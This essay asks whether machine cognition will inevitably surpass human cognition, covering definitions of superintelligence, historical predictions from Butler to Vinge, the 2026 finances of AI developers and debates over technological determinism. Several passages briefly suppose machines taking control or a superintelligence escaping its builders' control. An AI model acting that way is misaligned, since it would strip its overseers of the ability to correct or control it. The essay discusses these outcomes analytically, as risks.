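# Will machine cognition inevitably surpass human cognition?

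## What does it mean to say that machine cognition will inevitably surpass ours?

Machine cognition is the perceiving, learning, reasoning, planning and inventing that an artificial system does, whether or not the system is conscious. Writers have predicted since at least 1863 that it will one day exceed human cognition, and many have added that nothing can stop this. The prediction usually rests on two arguments. The first is that evolution produced the human brain without foresight and under tight constraints, so a better mind is physically possible and engineers could build it. The second is that a machine that thinks better than people do would bring its builders so much wealth, power and knowledge that somebody will build it. This second argument is a case of technological determinism, the view that physical constraints and incentives, rather than human choices, determine which technologies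 people develop.

### The argument, premise by premise

Joined together, the two arguments run like this:

1. Human cognition is not the best that is physically possible.
2. People can find and build something better.
3. Doing so brings large rewards.
4. People will not forgo rewards that large.

Therefore machines will surpass us.

Premises 1 and 2 rest on evolution. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, rejects the conclusion but finds this part of the case reasonable. He calls evolution a "greedy optimizer", a process that keeps each small change that helps at the time and cannot plan or easily undo an early choice. The British statistician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that neurons in the human cortex may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and that our heads may be about as large as they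 can be without making us top-heavy. A computer the size of a building does not have these limits. But Good also raised a possibility that would count against premise 1. Any brain, real or artificial, might run into insurmountable problems of organisation above a certain number of neurons, much as a business can grow too large to run. He thought other explanations of our limits more acceptable, but he did not rule this one out.

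One can also accept premise 1 and doubt premise 2. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, Alan Turing compared programming a computer to behave like a brain to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island. The writer has too little paper, just as Turing had too little computer storage, and wouldn't know what to write anyway. The brain shows that matter can think, but it doesn't show whether engineers can work out how to make a machine do the same, or do better.

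Premises 3 and 4 serve a different purpose. The argument from evolution supports the claim that machine cognition can surpass ours, and the argument from reward supports the claim that it will. The conclusion needs both. A perpetual-motion machine would make its inventor very rich, but nobody has built one because it would break the laws of thermodynamics, and money spent trying is wasted. Showing that something is possible isn't enough to predict that people will build it either. No law of nature rules out a solid granite pyramid a kilometre high, but nobody has built one because nobody would profit from it.

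If someone gives premise 1 a probability of 90%, and each later premise 90% given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 66% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656). For that chance to reach 99%, each premise needs a probability of about 99.75%. That much confidence is hard to justify for premise 4, which is a prediction about how people will behave.

### What counts as surpassing

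"Better" has to mean the same thing in all four premises, and in practice it tends to drift.

In the weakest sense, machine cognition surpasses ours when a machine outperforms people at one task. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) describes two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon University that played chess at grandmaster level, among the world's top hundred players. No robot of that time could see and grasp the pieces on a real board as well as an average person. Surpassing people at a single task can be established without an argument about inevitability.

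The claim that machines will surpass people at most paid work is larger, and also slightly different, because it depends partly on cost. A machine that drafts contracts a little worse than a solicitor, at a hundredth of the fee, can still take the solicitor's clients. So machines could replace workers without thinking better than they do. Machines that do think better could also fail to replace workers, if running them cost more than a salary.

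Surpassing human cognition could also mean surpassing it in every domain, as in most of the famous definitions. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The definition does guarantee a machine that beats human designers, but an explosion also depends on how large each improvement would be and whether improvements become harder to find as designs get better, which the definition does not settle.

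The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), used a looser definition that has since become the common one: a superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Because of the words "virtually all", a machine could be very bad at judging jokes and still meet Bostrom's definition, whereas Good's requires it to outperform humans at everything.

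Neither definition clearly covers the strongest sense, in which machines surpass what humans can do together. A machine could outdo every individual human and still fall short of this. No single person knows how to make an airliner from raw ore, for example, yet people working together make airliners every week. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used this stronger sense when they wrote of systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". Once machines can outdo any individual, they may be closer to outdoing humanity as a whole than it seems. Good noted in 1962 that machines could link up and act as a single machine, while human committees have to rely on speech, which is slow.

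The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). A "weakly superhuman" mind is like ours but runs much faster. A "strongly superhuman" mind differs in what it can grasp. Vinge illustrated the difference by asking whether a thousand years of doggy living, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. A fast copy of an ordinary human mind would surpass us at every task with a deadline, but perhaps not at any other task.

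Shifting between senses of "surpass" undermines the argument, because each premise is easiest to defend in a different sense. Premise 1, that the brain falls short of an optimum (the best design by a stated measure under stated constraints), is clearest for narrow skills such as arithmetic. Premise 3, that the rewards are large, is clearest for paid work. The conclusion that alarms people concerns every domain, or all of humanity together, and showing premise 1 for arithmetic and premise 3 for office work does not yet support either version. The wider senses also assume that whole minds can be ranked on a single scale, which is doubtful when a system is far ahead of people at some things and behind at others.

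### How strong a claim is "inevitable"?

Writers use "inevitable" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that machine cognition could surpass ours, in the sense that no law of nature rules it out. A stronger claim is that this is likely unless something stops it. Philosophers call such an obstacle a defeater, and it could be a catastrophe, a physical limit or a decision not to proceed. A still stronger claim is that mach. cognition is bound to surpass ours eventually, whatever anyone chooses. The strongest claim is that this is bound to happen within a definite time. Borretti calls this "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years.

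Machines could be certain to surpass us eventually and still be unlikely to do so in the next decade. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that somebody builds the first machine to surpass us, and that nothing can ever end the attempt. The chance that it happens is then just under 10% within ten years, 63% within a century, and above 99.99% within a thousand years.

Let p be the yearly chance that a machine surpassing human cognition is built, and q the yearly chance of something that permanently prevents it, such as the collapse of technical civilisation. The chance that the machine is ever built is then roughly p/(p + q). If p is one percent and q is half a percent, that comes to two in three. Even if the machine's arrival is likely, it is inevitable only if q is zero.

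A decision not to proceed does not clearly belong in q, because people can reverse it. A ban instead lowers p for as long as it holds. The best argument for eventual inevitability is probably that the builders have to succeed only once, so a ban must hold every year to stop them. But this sort of certainty is easy to establish, since almost anything will happen over the entire future of humanity, as Borretti observes, and human extinction is also "inevitable", if only because of thermodynamics.

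Borretti worries about how people use this easy certainty. Someone argues that humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence a million years from now, which may well be true, and concludes that we should build superintelligent AI today. Borretti compares this to reasoning that since I will die some day, I might as well die now. The argument has two mistakes. First, "eventually" is compatible with any probability for the next ten years, as the toy numbers show. Second, even if the date were right, a forecast that something will happen is no reason to hurry it along.

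Once n has a value, evidence can count against the claim. Borretti rejects the version in which artificial general intelligence (roughly, a machine with human competence across the board) is 5-inevitable and superintelligence is 10-inevitable, because progress depends on a very small set of people and companies that must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move forward slightly. Present-day determinists interpret this situation quite differently.

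### The claim from 1863 to 1993

In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* was published, the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed a letter from Samuel Butler under the title *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler, a young sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a well-known novelist, wrote it under the name Cellarius. He compared the simple lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, and contrasted the "gigantic strides" of machinery with the slow progress of animals and plants. He suggested that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among living things. He predicted that "in the course of ages" we would find ourselves the inferior race, and he called this outcome "simply a question of time".

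This is eventual inevitability with no n. Butler argued mostly from incentive, saying that machines improve faster than we do and that people have every reason to keep improving them. He did not claim that the brain is badly designed. He thought that machines might even come to reproduce without us, since "man's interest lies in that direction". Then he called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of it. Still, it is awkward to be certain of an outcome and urge readers to prevent it, as some later writers have also done.

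Turing gave a reason, which Butler had not, to think that a machine could do what a brain does. He explained in his broadcast that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with a suitable programme it can imitate any other machine that takes in data and prints out results. If a brain is a machine of that sort, a computer can imitate it. Turing acknowledged that the argument also requires the brain's behaviour to be predictable by calculation, which the astronomer Arthur Eddington had doubted because of quantum indeterminacy. The computer must also be fast and large enough, probably at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester machine of the time.

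That argument goes only as far as parity with us. Turing's claim about the step beyond was conditional: if a machine can think, "it might think more intelligently than we do". He remarked that pigs or rats might also supersede us, though we feel that this would take several million years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, and that "if it comes at all" it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. He was bolder in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, published after his death. There he thought it probable that thinking machines, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

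Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave both halves of the modern argument in a few pages in 1962. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this last machine and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected the cost to be very high but called it "cheap at the price". He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case science would have to look to specially bred men and women, but he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed.

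I. J. Good first guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978. By 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that one would be built within the twentieth century, and he claimed that the survival of man depended on building it early. Both dates passed without such a machine. These failures count against Good's dates but not against the claim that one will be built eventually. That is as much a weakness of the claim as a strength, because no missed date can refute it.

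Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, was just as confident but gave a different date. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that machines would become as complex as ourselves within the next century and then grow into "something transcending everything we know". By 1994 he had a timetable, partly modelled on the evolution of animal minds, for four generations of robots lasting about a decade each. They would progress from reptile-scale computing power in 2000–2010 to human-scale reasoning in 2030–2040. In his account, ordinary commerce drove this progress. The best robots of 1994 cost as much as houses and had the intelligence of insects, but their few profitable uses encouraged the research behind the next generation.

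Vinge made the argument from reward explicit. He used "the Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress and our models of the future stop working, and he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed that it might not happen at all, because the philosophers' arguments against machine minds might be sound, or because single neurons might compute so much that the hardware of 1992 was ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. But he doubted only whether the Singularity was possible, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will".

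His claim is a little wider than a claim about machines, since two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence are joining people closely to computers and improving the human brain biologically. His reason for thinking prohibition hopeless is nonetheless the one that people still give for AI. He wrote that even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, work would go on, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage too great to pass up. A country that forbids such advances merely ensures that someone else gets them first. This argument requires a rival who is able to build the machine, beyond the reach of the ban, and more attracted by the advantage than frightened of the result.

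## How large are the rewards of advanced AI, and how do they drive its development?

Vinge thought the advantages of automation were too great for any country to pass up, but he didn't estimate their size. Premise 3 needs at least a rough estimate. It also needs a way for the reward to reach the builders before they finish, because they have to pay for computers during development.

### How one model pays for the next

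Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, depend on income from each model to help train the next. When a developer releases a more capable model, customers buy more, and the developer spends the income on computing power and staff to train its successor. If the successor is better still, it earns more. But a developer has to order computing power long before it knows what the next model will earn. Investors cover the gap between spending and income because they expect the revenue to come.

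The best public record of this loop is Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus that the maker of the Claude models had to publish before selling shares. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, only about $2.4 billion of that went on serving customers, who paid the company $16.3 billion, nearly seven times as much. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion, about two-thirds of the spending, went on training, research and internal use.

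The first step of the loop, that a better model earns more, is the easiest to doubt because prices and habit also affect sales. Two episodes from 2026 support it. OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September, then stalled after GPT-6.2, which users liked less, according to unnamed insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140% to about 47% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly attributes to a period when its models compared badly with rivals' in practical use. But OpenAI was also cutting prices aggressively, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* notes, so model quality can't be the whole explanation.

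Expected revenue drives AI development even more than current revenue does. In November 2026 Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion of shares to the public, the largest such sale on record, and seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about $104.8 billion after fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), and listed computing, infrastructure, hiring and keeping employees among the uses. The expected proceeds were about three times the $33.2 billion that customers had paid Anthropic in the first nine months of the year.

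Anthropic had already committed much of this money and far more. Its purchase commitments and leases totaled about $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* points out that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup that spending.

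Some of the investors are also suppliers. Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic alongside the public sale. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Anthropic had committed to spend about $114.5 billion on Google's cloud computing over the following seven to ten years, so money that Google invests can come back to it as sales. This isn't improper, but a supplier may invest partly to secure an order, which makes its investment weaker evidence of what AI is worth than an investment from someone who only wants the returns.

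### What the companies earned and spent in 2026

Anthropic is legally responsible for the figures in its prospectus, which Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss* and others reported. OpenAI is still private and releases a few figures itself, but most published figures about it come from unnamed sources, including those in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) and CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

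| Measure | Amount | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue, July to September 2026 | about $17 billion | Company filing, via Asianet Newsable |
| Anthropic, annualised revenue, end of October | about $81 billion | Company filing, via Mint |
| Anthropic, operating loss, July to September | $567 million | Company, via PYMNTS |
| OpenAI, revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source, via The Straits Times |
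| OpenAI, operating loss, July to September | $10.9 billion | Unnamed source, via PYMNTS |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue, end of September | close to $50 billion | Its chief financial officer, via Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue, end of November | $50 billion | Unnamed sources, via Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI, expected cash outflow, 2026 | $45 billion | Unnamed sources, via CNA |

Annualised revenue expresses a company's current rate of revenue as a yearly figure. OpenAI combines the revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, so its figure can be much higher than what the company takes in during any actual year. Reports in September had put the figure near $70 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the later drop to $50 billion partly to a different accounting treatment.

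The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first six months of 2026 came through these partners, so the true gap is probably smaller than $7 billion a quarter.

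Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of that was an accounting charge rather than spending. Investors had lent Anthropic money through notes they could swap for shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and accounting rules require Anthropic to record that rise as a loss.

Spending on the underlying data centres is much larger than the revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic. The Financial Times added up the companies' own 2026 spending plans for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta after their first-quarter results and got about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion, as Fortune reported in July, and Alphabet has raised its plan to between $195 billion and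 $205 billion, as SiliconANGLE reported the same month. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year at that pace. The two totals needn't match, because the four larger companies also use their data centres for advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services, but they are spending a good part of the money in the hope of revenue that doesn't exist yet.

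Investment that depends on expected rewards can also slow. CNA's unnamed sources said that by early December OpenAI had reduced the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was seeking, although it expected revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. Doubts about whether data centres would pay for themselves quickly enough had already caused technology shares to fall worldwide, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Meta was nonetheless trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares.

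### Russell's estimate of the whole prize

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimated the value of human-level AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) by supposing that it would raise everyone on Earth to a standard of living considered respectable in a rich country. He took this to require roughly a tenfold increase in world output, which was then about $75 trillion a year, so the gain would be about $675 trillion a year.

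Economists discount a yearly gain to turn it into a single sum. At a discount rate of 5%, a dollar next year is worth 1/1.05 of a dollar today, a dollar the year after is worth 1/1.05², and so on. A gain of G dollars a year that continues forever adds up to G/r, where r is the discount rate. Russell's sum is $675 trillion divided by 0.05, or $13,500 trillion.

The formula applies to a gain that starts almost at once and at full size. If human-level AI takes T years to arrive, the value today is G/r divided by (1 + r)^T. At a rate of 5%, a 20-year delay makes the divisor 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, which reduces the value from $13,500 trillion to about $5,100 trillion. The result also depends heavily on the rate. At 10%, the same gain is worth $6,750 trillion if it starts now and about $1,000 trillion if it starts in 20 years.

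Even the smallest of these numbers is about a thousand times what the four technology giants plan to spend. But Russell assumed the tenfold increase rather than deriving it from a model of what machines would produce, or of the land, energy and materials they would need. He wasn't selling a product, since much of the book is a warning about such systems. The estimate is best read as the reward if AI could do nearly all the work that people now do, and it is a poor guide to the value of AI that only helps them.

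### Do replacements pay better than assistants?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that AI which only helps people can't last as the main form of the technology. They compare giving a human cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm that picks up rubbish, with building a humanoid robot that does the whole job. However good the equipment gets, a person still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once without any cleaners. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job, so technology that replaces workers will eventually drive out tools that help them.

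The argument is strong where workers are scarce, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose a cleaner earns $20 an hour and cleans two rooms in that time, or $10 a room. Better equipment lets her clean four, at $5 a room. A hotel group with a thousand rooms still needs 250 hours of labor a day, and it can't open the rooms if it can't find the cleaners. Robots remove that limit, but they now have to clean a room for less than $5 rather than less than $10. Every improvement in workers' equipment makes the robots that would replace them harder to sell, and Barnett and colleagues leave this out.

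They accept that AI will help workers in the short run, because its abilities are still limited, but write that in the long run substitutes "will likely be far more competitive, making their creation inevitable". The room-cleaning example supports "likely" but not "inevitable". It also doesn't involve a machine that thinks better than people, since the robot cleans the room "like a human would".

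The three authors founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. An engineer who believes full automation is coming whatever he does has one less reason to turn the job down. That doesn't refute the argument, but it is a reason to want independent evidence.

### What users have gained so far

Some of the best evidence concerns software, the trade in which AI has spread fastest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

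A simple model shows how 180% more code could lead to only 30% more releases. Suppose that coding is a fraction s of the work behind a release, that AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and that the rest of the work takes as long as before. Releases then come 1/(1 − s + s/2.8) times as fast, which equals 1.3 if coding is about 36% of the work. With that share, even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only about 56%, because people would still review, test and decide what to build at the old speed. The model is crude, partly because 180% is the top of the range and more code is not the same as faster coding.

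This result arguably supports Barnett and colleagues. If the remaining human work is holding back releases, a machine that did all of it would be worth far more than one that only writes code. The downloads are harder to reconcile with their view, because automating every step of making software wouldn't give anyone more hours in the day to use it. A shortage of demand, rather than labour, may therefore limit some of the promised reward.

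The consultancy McKinsey found something similar across whole companies in *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms that reported any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. These are managers' own judgements, though, and managers may not be able to tell how much of a year's profit came from AI.

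Firms keep buying AI all the same. The number of customers paying Anthropic $100,000 or more a year rose from under 1,000 to almost 12,000 in twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Firms may see gains that haven't reached their accounts, or they may be afraid of falling behind. But Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that after a brief craze for "tokenmaxxing" (a token is the small unit of text by which developers charge), companies of all kinds began to watch their AI spending more closely and limit what engineers could use. Developers' revenue is less secure than its growth suggests if it depends on customers who can't yet find the benefit in their own earnings.

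### Exceeding people, or matching them cheaply

Premise 3 is that building something better than human cognition brings large rewards, but much of the money in 2026 was paid for work people can already do. Anthropic's growth came largely from businesses that used Claude to write software and handle office work. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra for high-volume jobs such as processing invoices and entering data, at half the price of two other models in its range. An invoice is either right or wrong, so once a model gets it right as often as a careful clerk, a more capable model adds little and the customer cares about the price.

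A developer could therefore grow very rich without building a model that surpasses any human. That weakens the argument that rewards will push AI past the human level, though perhaps less than it first appears to. Customers compare a model with rival models as well as with a human clerk, and OpenAI's disappointing autumn shows how quickly sales can suffer when they aren't impressed. This competition keeps pushing developers to improve their models, and it doesn't naturally stop at the human level. Some work, such as designing chips or trading shares, also has no ceiling on performance, and a slightly better answer can be worth a fortune. But competition also pushes developers to cut costs. Anthropic said in September that a task cost about 40% less with its Opus 5.5 model than with Opus 5, and a customer with a pile of invoices may value that more than extra intelligence.

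Matching people cheaply is worth much less in science, because nobody needs the same discovery twice. If there are rewards for building machines that surpass people, they should be clearest in science, and two announcements from the autumn of 2026 help to test this.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It had used the same model for its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to The Next Web, the manuscripts include a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, and a result about where there are no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

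Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. Mathematicians still have to judge whether that statement is the one they cared about and whether the theorem is interesting. With 722 manuscripts to read, they may become the slow part of the process, as reviewers and testers did in the software example.

The second announcement led to a dispute over credit. On 23 September Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* Both accounts can be true, since "helped" could mean anything from having the key idea to refining other people's ideas. The value of Claude's help depends on how much it sped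 up the discovery, which may be very little if the group was already close.

Neither announcement is likely to have earned its company much money directly, since nobody can patent a theorem and an enzyme needs much more work to become a product. But a developer gains a reputation that helps it recruit researchers and persuade investors. In the video that promoted Anthropic's share sale, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "we can create an age of miracles" in which humanity solves problems that have eluded it for millennia. Scientific rewards already help drive AI development in this way, because they are part of what shareholders are paying for.

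### Would the gains reach those who pay for them?

Russell's $13,500 trillion is a gain to the whole world. The people who pay for AI development respond to their own share, which is usually small because competitors copy an invention and prices fall. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States had kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations, and that nearly all the rest had gone to consumers.

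Anthropic's accounts are consistent with either reading of its prospects. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after it had also paid for marketing and the partners who resell Claude. These are good margins, but research spending slightly exceeded what was left. Future profits also depend on other companies. SpaceX charges Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month to use its chips, and Meta and Microsoft, which had spent billions on Anthropic's technology, have begun steering their staff towards their own tools. Workers whom AI replaces lose wages, and they share in the gains only through lower prices, public spending or any shares they own.

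Even a small share of the rewards can be enough to justify investment in advanced AI. If developers kept 2.2% of the $5,100 trillion in the version of Russell's calculation with a 20-year delay, they would receive about $112 trillion. An investor who gave the project a 1% chance of success would value that share at $1.1 trillion, slightly more than everything Anthropic has committed to spend.

However, private investors in risky companies rarely accept a return of 5% a year. At 15%, with the same delay, share and odds, the prize is worth only about $60 billion, less than Anthropic's bills for a single year. So investors have good reason to fund AI if they expect it to do most human work within a few years, but hardly any if they expect to wait 20 years. A government can reason differently because it can count its citizens' gains as well as what its companies keep.

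## Do large rewards make a technology unavoidable?

Premise 4 is that people will not forgo rewards as large as those of advanced AI. People have forgone some large rewards, so the dispute is over which ones they can forgo, and for how long.

### The determinist case

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", according to the journalist Garrison Lovely, who argues the opposite in his newsletter, Obsolete. Barnett and colleagues defend Altman's view much more fully in their essay. They compare humanity to a stream that eventually reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. They expect roughly the same technologies to arrive "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever anyone decides.

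Much of Barnett and colleagues' evidence consists of inventions that two people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through the solution. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain a month later. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's was the thirty-ninth. Barnett and colleagues also cite GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, only about two years after enough computing power became available.

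If Hall had never been born, aluminium would probably have become cheap at about the same time, because Héroult had the same idea. That isn't very surprising, since the two chemists drew on the same published science and hoped to sell to the same sort of customer. Their story shows that an invention rarely depends on one person. It doesn't show that an invention would happen despite a determined effort to prevent it, because nobody was trying to stop them.

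Civilisations that had no contact with each other make a better test. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been isolated from each other for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both civilisations had irrigated fields, street grids, the number zero, dyed cotton, money, tax officials and standing armies. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

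In *Technocalvinism*, Drago offers the wheel as a counterexample. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull a cart. Drago doesn't accept it, because people can push carts and because the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals. He also mentions the geared astronomical calculator that Greeks built in the second century BC, which had no equal for at least 1,500 years. *No True Scotland*, an essay that collects other such cases, concludes that technology could develop along more paths than we would naively assume.

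A society can leave a useful idea alone for centuries, but the Aztecs could do so only until people with better weapons arrived. This suggests a more careful version of determinism. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed one, "military–economic adaptationism", in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). On this view, when several states compete and one adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the others must copy it or risk defeat. In the long run the technology spreads, even if most people would have preferred a world without it. Dafoe thought that determinists and their critics could both be right at different scales. Competition may determine what happens across a continent over centuries and still leave a single country a good deal of choice for a decade.

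Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* argues that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that the structure of the international system affects how hard they compete. If so, a treaty or anything else that reduces competition also weakens the pressure to adopt. Dafoe's mechanism also depends on the technology benefiting whoever adopts it. Adopting a superintelligence that escaped its builders' control would be a mistake, and competition can weed out a mistake only if people can make it more than once.

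Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, looked much further ahead. His "technological completion conjecture" is that, as long as research and development don't effectively cease, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Under this conjecture, funding decisions change when and in what order capabilities arrive, but not which capabilities people eventually obtain. A neglected capability may arrive by an indirect route, or general progress may make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

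Bostrom accepted that the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, as would happen under a permanent ban on superintelligence. He also noted that having a capability doesn't imply using it. That distinction is clear for a bomb, but less clear for a machine that can act on its own once switched on.

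Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that anyone certain of transformative AI has a very heavy burden of proof, since they must be sure that intelligence without biology is possible and that we could recognise it, that history will keep working much as it has, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. This seems right for predictions about the next ten years. A prediction with no date can assume less, because even slow progress would eventually be enough if it never stopped.

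### Technologies that people tried to restrain

Barnett and colleagues argue that prevention fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" that nothing else can provide, not that every technology is unstoppable. Drago objects that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, since its defenders can say that any technology people failed to develop lacked decisive advantages. The objection is fair if they judge the advantages afterwards, but much weaker if somebody can estimate the advantages independently before checking what people did.

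The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which people might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Nuclear power is one of its main examples. A Californian utility cancelled a plant at Bodega Bay in 1964, Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors. Safety rules in the United States have made plants ten times as expensive to build, according to the group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023). In its list of cases, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, the group estimates that this restraint loses between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, and between 1,000 and 10,000 lives.

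France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, so Borretti exaggerates in *On Inevitability* when he calls it "effectively illegal everywhere". Some countries prevented nuclear power, others slowed it, and fossil fuels mostly took its place. Barnett and colleagues can therefore say that nuclear power was easy to give up because a substitute was available. But people can also choose to create substitutes. Drago points out that governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it became competitive with coal.

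Restraint in building nuclear plants also made later restraint easier. Until about 1970, each doubling of total nuclear capacity had reduced the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. AI Impacts explains that countries then built fewer plants, so builders gained less experience and nuclear power stayed expensive. Limits on selling AI could have a similar effect, since each model's revenue helps pay for the next. The effect would be weaker if developers could keep improving a model by using it only internally.

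Nuclear weapons fit the determinists' rule much better, because no other weapon comes close to them in power. The United States built them within a few years of learning that they were feasible, and the Soviet Union followed four years later. The later record is more mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries would have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their programmes, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000.

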